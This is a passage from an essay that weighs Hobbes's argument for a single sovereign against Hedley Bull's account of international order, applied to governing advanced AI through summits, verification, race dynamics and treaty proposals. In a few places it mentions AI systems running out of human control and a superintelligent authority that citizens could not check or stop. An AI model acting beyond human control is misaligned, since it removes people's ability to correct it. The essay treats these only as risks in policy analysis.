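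In a 1966 essay, Bull judged states "capable of agreeing only for certain minimum purposes" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Pluralist Diplomatic Relations*). By that standard, a summit can symbolise a society of states without strong commitments, but it does need rules that the participants acknowledge. Hosts have attempted this symbolic function since Sunak invited China. The clearest thing any government has done in response to the summits is to fund the next one. The summits have therefore symbolised shared acceptance of the old rules of diplomacy, because rivals came and treated one another as equals, but not of rules about AI.

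## Whether this diplomacy answers the Hobbesian case for one authority

The people who most want rules about AI think it could kill a large part of humanity. Some of them doubt that governments would follow any rules unless a single authority could force them to. Their reasoning goes back to Thomas Hobbes, although Hobbes never proposed a world government.

### From unreliable promises to a single authority

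In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 after years of civil war in England, Hobbes imagined people without a government. All of them are dangerous, since even "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest" by a plot or with the help of friends. If two of them agree to lay down their weapons, whoever does so first has no assurance that the other will follow, so the agreement is void as soon as either reasonably suspects the other. Hobbes wrote in *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of the book, that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words."

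People who can't rely on promises have reason to act first. Hobbes called this "anticipation", by which he meant overpowering others before they become strong enough to be a threat. Even those who would be content with what they have must do it, because some of their neighbours want more. He thought people in this position were in a state of war even on days when nobody fought, much as a spell of bad weather includes the hours between showers. His remedy was for everyone to submit to a sovereign strong enough to punish those who broke their word.

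The Hobbesian argument, applied to states and AI, is that governments cannot rely on each other's promises, fear makes each of them race or strike first, and AI makes the consequences intolerable, so only one authority can control AI.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) states the first two for AI. Nations cannot reliably give up AI's military advantages while an adversary might break an agreement to do so, so they are under overwhelming pressure to keep developing AI.

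The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for the other two in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asked how civilisation would have survived if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He argued that if some future invention were that easy to misuse, the world would need much stronger policing to stop individuals and much stronger global governance to stop states. He offered this as a possibility to take seriously, and acknowledged that a world government could itself become a danger.

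*Lev-AI-athan*, an essay in the newsletter The Slow Panic, borrows openly from Hobbes to describe an "AI Leviathan", a single AI system or agency with the power to stop anyone from destroying the world. States would give up their right to build or use AI weapons on their own in return for its protection. The essay ends by calling for limits on this authority, though Hobbes would have resisted them.

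### Bull's reply

Bull answered Hobbes in the second chapter of *The Anarchical Society*. Hobbes had written that people without a government have no industry, trade or arts, because nobody can be sure of enjoying the results of his work. States have no government above them, but their farms, ports and universities still operate. Hobbes himself acknowledged this when he compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another, but added that they "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects".

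Hobbes also thought that right and wrong had no place without a common power. Bull replied that states do recognise obligations to each other. A government that breaks a treaty usually denies it or offers an excuse, and it would have no reason to do either if it thought itself free to do as it liked. Bull accepted only one part of the comparison, that states are always ready for war.

Bull also doubted Hobbes's picture of life under a government. People obey rules partly from fear of punishment, but also from habit, mutual interest or a sense of community. And a government cannot guarantee peace, since England had one when civil war broke out in Hobbes's lifetime.

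Bull's last point was that states are much harder to kill than people. He borrowed it partly from Spinoza, who observed that a person alone has to sleep, falls ill and grows old, whereas a state can guard itself at all hours. Conquering a large country used to take months or years, and a great power had little to fear from a small one. States might therefore be able to tolerate a lack of government that individuals would find unbearable. *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* finds the same idea in Hobbes, who worried less about anarchy among states than among individuals because he thought states were at less risk.

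Nuclear weapons weaken this point, as Bull admitted. The Prussian general Clausewitz had written that war never consists of a single instantaneous blow. Bull thought people now had to ask whether it could, and so whether states had become as vulnerable as individuals always were. He did not conclude that states needed a world government, because each nuclear power could strike back after an attack, which made a deliberate attack irrational. He knew that this gave no protection against accidents.

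Sætra (2022), in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government*, thinks Bull conceded too little. Nuclear weapons can destroy a state suddenly, and a state's decision-makers can be assassinated like anyone else. Sætra also argues that people cooperated in Hobbes's state of nature. They lived in families, formed alliances and could be bound by some agreements, such as a promise to pay a ransom, but they had no assurance that the cooperation would last. If he is right, states could trade, sign treaties and attend AI summits for centuries without leaving the state of nature. Sætra's examples are the war in Ukraine and climate change, and he mentions AI only when discussing other writers.

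Advanced AI could further weaken Bull's point about vulnerability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that AI might discover a "superweapon" that gives one state a monopoly of power. For example, a country whose AI could locate every enemy submarine and shut down enemy command networks might attack without fear of retaliation. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise argues that a race to superintelligence threatens the nuclear stability that has rested on retaliation. AI might also make Hobbes's remark that the weakest can kill the strongest true of countries, if a few people with an engineered virus could do the damage that once took an army.

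Bull also took for granted that governments can keep order at home. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) fear that AI as capable as a human could produce either a "despotic Leviathan", which watches and controls everyone, or an "absent Leviathan", which loses its authority to private groups with powerful AI. A government that had lost its authority in this way could not promise Beijing or Washington anything about what its own companies would do.

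### Promises that nobody has been tempted to break

The first premise is about reliability, so the best evidence against it would be a government keeping a promise despite having much to gain by breaking it. The AI diplomacy of 2023 to 2026 includes no such case. Biden and Xi ruled out letting a machine launch nuclear weapons when they met in Lima, but neither side is known to have wanted this at the time, and most of the summit texts were too vague to break.

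The closest thing to a test of Hobbes's argument involved a company, and the outcome supported him. Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training under certain conditions because it feared that less careful rivals would carry on. Anthropic is subject to a government, but that government had not made the pledge enforceable, so the company, like the first man to lay down his weapon, had no assurance that others would do the same.

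A Hobbesian would add that talk without enforcement is poor evidence that a government will keep its commitments. A government that meant to cheat would send the same delegates and endorse the same declarations as one that meant to comply. Even excellent diplomacy cannot rule out cheating, as the history of biological weapons shows.

In 1972 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain opened a treaty banning biological weapons for signature. Diplomats had communicated, found common ground and negotiated a text, and the treaty came to symbolise a rule that almost every state now accepts. But it provided for no inspections. Within about two years, the Soviet government had begun to expand its weapons programme through supposedly civilian institutes, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least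 sixty-six people. When American diplomats asked what had happened, Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

All five of Bull's functions had been operating to some degree, and they neither prevented nor revealed the violation. The same could happen with AI, where a government might host a summit while secretly training a model it had promised not to build.

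A follower of Bull could reply by citing the treaty on medium-range nuclear missiles that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles in under four years, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. No common power forced them to. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied, but by then the treaty had lasted three decades. Negotiators can therefore make promises more reliable by arranging for each side to monitor the other.

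It is uncertain which of the two cases AI resembles more. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes limiting how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. Governments would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. Big data centres are hard to hide, so this part looks more like counting missiles. But the plan also restricts research that would make models more capable or let people train them across scattered sites. A dozen researchers are much easier to hide than a data centre, so inspectors looking for them would face a problem closer to that of the Soviet institutes.

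### Whether fear has to lead to a race

The second premise depends on what each government expects to gain by winning. Suppose a government has to decide whether to limit its most dangerous AI work and gives each outcome a score from 0 (worst) to 4 (best).

| The government's choice | Score if the rival holds back | Score if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, believing the winner will control its AI | 4 | 1 |
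| Race, believing the winner may lose control of its AI | 2 | 1 |

A government that believes the winner will stay in control does better by racing, whatever its rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance cannot solve it. A sincere promise by the rival to hold back makes racing more attractive, because its score rises from 1 to 4. Only inspections and penalties, or some other change to the scores, could help.

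A government that fears losing control is in a different position, which *The Manhattan Trap* calls a trust dilemma. It would rather hold back if its rival does too. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. The expected score is 3*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, for racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half, and diplomacy can raise *p*.

Hobbes's fear still matters, however. If being left behind would mean conquest, a government might score that outcome −4 instead of 0. It would then need to be more than 83 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, and few governments have ever been that sure of an enemy.

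*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a more detailed model that includes each side's capacity, the size of the winner's advantage and how uncertain everyone is. Under some conditions, self-interest favours a moratorium on superintelligence. There seems to be little room for one at present, though there are signs that this is starting to change.

Diplomacy can provide evidence of which dilemma the governments think they are in. Scott Bessent named AI agents that run out of control as a common danger, and Xi has repeatedly called for AI to remain under human control. If both mean it, they have some reason to want mutual restraint. But Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to protect America's lead, which suggests he still expects winning to be worth a lot. Neither government is known to have slowed its AI work because of anything the other told it. No state is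 known to have attacked a rival's AI laboratories to stop it from winning, so Hobbes's "anticipation" has so far taken the form of racing.

### When one failure is too many

Diplomats cannot settle whether AI makes the stakes intolerable, since that depends mainly on the technology. At most, shared scientific reports can help governments agree on the danger. Bull counted international relations as orderly if war was the exception, so his idea of order allows for an occasional disaster. That idea becomes hard to accept if the danger from AI is as great as Bostrom feared, because humanity might not survive even one disaster.

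Small risks also add up. An arrangement with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has about a 40 per cent chance of failing within fifty years. Most diplomats would be proud of a treaty that reliable, though a Hobbesian could reasonably consider it too risky. But a single authority might also fail, by becoming corrupt, losing control of its own AI or falling to a coup, and no rival would be left to limit the damage. The Hobbesian has to show that one authority would fail less often than several governments watching each other, and nobody has reliable figures for either.

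A related worry is that this diplomacy is slow. The United States and China took twenty-eight months to hold a second formal dialogue on AI. Governments can move faster when they want to. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and twenty-eight months later, in September 1987, governments signed a treaty limiting the chemicals responsible. Those governments were helped by years of earlier talks and an industry that could make substitutes.

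With AI, delay may also make an agreement harder to enforce. According to *The Closing Window*, once catastrophically dangerous models exist, governments would have to monitor how people use them as well as how companies train new ones. That could mean inspecting even small groups of chips, whereas today inspectors could enforce a treaty at a limited number of large sites.

The need for speed is also a problem for the Hobbesian case. Governments that cannot agree on thresholds for severe risk in two years are unlikely to agree on a world authority any sooner. A single country might establish one faster by force, but that would create a much more immediate danger.

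### Agreed or imposed

Governments once tried to put a dangerous technology under a single authority by agreement. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations an international body that would control atomic energy from the uranium mine onwards. The body could punish violators, and no state could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and discuss inspections afterwards. Neither government would carry out its side first, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own.

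The Hobbesian can take this as proof that promises fail without a common power. But it also shows that governments need to trust each other a great deal before they can create one. The unreliable promises that Hobbes gives as the reason for a common power also make it harder for states to establish one voluntarily.

A joint AI project would face the same problem. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers replacing today's competing companies with one global project, which could spend more on safety without fear of being overtaken. The project would require perhaps unprecedented coordination, and if it succeeded, it might become more powerful than any state that founded it. A Chinese or American leader would have to hand over their country's best laboratories before knowing who would control the project.

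The other route is force. Bull wrote in a later essay, which Sætra quotes, that Hobbes's theory leaves us without "any good reason to resist the establishment of a world government by conquest". Hobbes thought a conqueror's authority was as good as one that people had agreed to. *Lev-AI-athan* recalls Bertrand Russell's argument, after the Second World War, that the United States should use its early lead to enforce a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Today's equivalent would be a government project to build superintelligence first and stop everyone else from building it.

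*Superintelligence Strategy* describes such a project as a desert compound full of top researchers, with strategic monopoly as its stated goal. Beijing would almost certainly notice a compound like that in America. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that a state which cannot keep up in an arms race may try to disrupt its rival's programme, and that the advocates of an American project have given China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and an attempt to impose a single authority could therefore start the war that the authority was supposed to prevent.

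This is the best argument on Bull's side. In 1966 he made a more general version of it, writing that the dangers of many sovereign states had to be weighed against those of forcing hostile communities to live under one government. A Hobbesian could answer that the risk of war lasts only until someone wins, while the risk from a divided world never ends, though this might persuade only people who are confident they would survive the war.

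Even if a single authority came into being peacefully, others would have to rely on its promise to use its power well. *Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost*, a review of Daryl Levinson's book *Law for Leviathan* (2024), explains that on the strictest Hobbesian view, law comes only from the sovereign and so cannot bind the sovereign. On that view, the authority's promise would be as unreliable as the promises it had replaced. If constitutions can restrain governments without anyone above them to enforce the rules, as they often do, then Hobbes was too pessimistic about promises, and the case for a single authority is weaker.

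The problem would be worse if the authority were a superintelligent machine. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) set six conditions for giving an AI a limited role in government and found that a superintelligence would fail four of them. Citizens might be unable to follow its reasons or challenge its decisions. Even if it never mistreated anyone, they would have no effective way to stop it from doing so.

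### What diplomacy rests on

Bull counted diplomacy as one of five institutions that keep order, and he never claimed that it could do so by itself. Little (2014), in *Hedley Bull's The Anarchical Society*, argues that the balance of power mattered most to Bull because it underpins the other four. Diplomacy depends on that balance because a state that no rival can resist has little need to bargain.

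Some current proposals also rely on a balance of power. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls a voluntary moratorium "more an aspiration than a viable plan" and recommends deterrence instead. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance through AI would threaten to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, at worst, by bombing its data centres. This requires no world authority and little trust, but each state would have to recognise a bid for dominance. A misread signal could lead to an attack on an ordinary data centre, so governments would still need diplomats.

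*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty between the United States and China. The two would halt work on superintelligence and verify each other's compliance. They would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and suppress any remaining AI development that posed a threat. For Brazil or France, this would look rather like Hobbes's common power, but the United States and China would have no such power over them. Their treaty would last only while neither could safely defy the other. If one secretly gained a decisive lead in AI, inspectors might discover the violation, but the other government might by then be too weak to respond.
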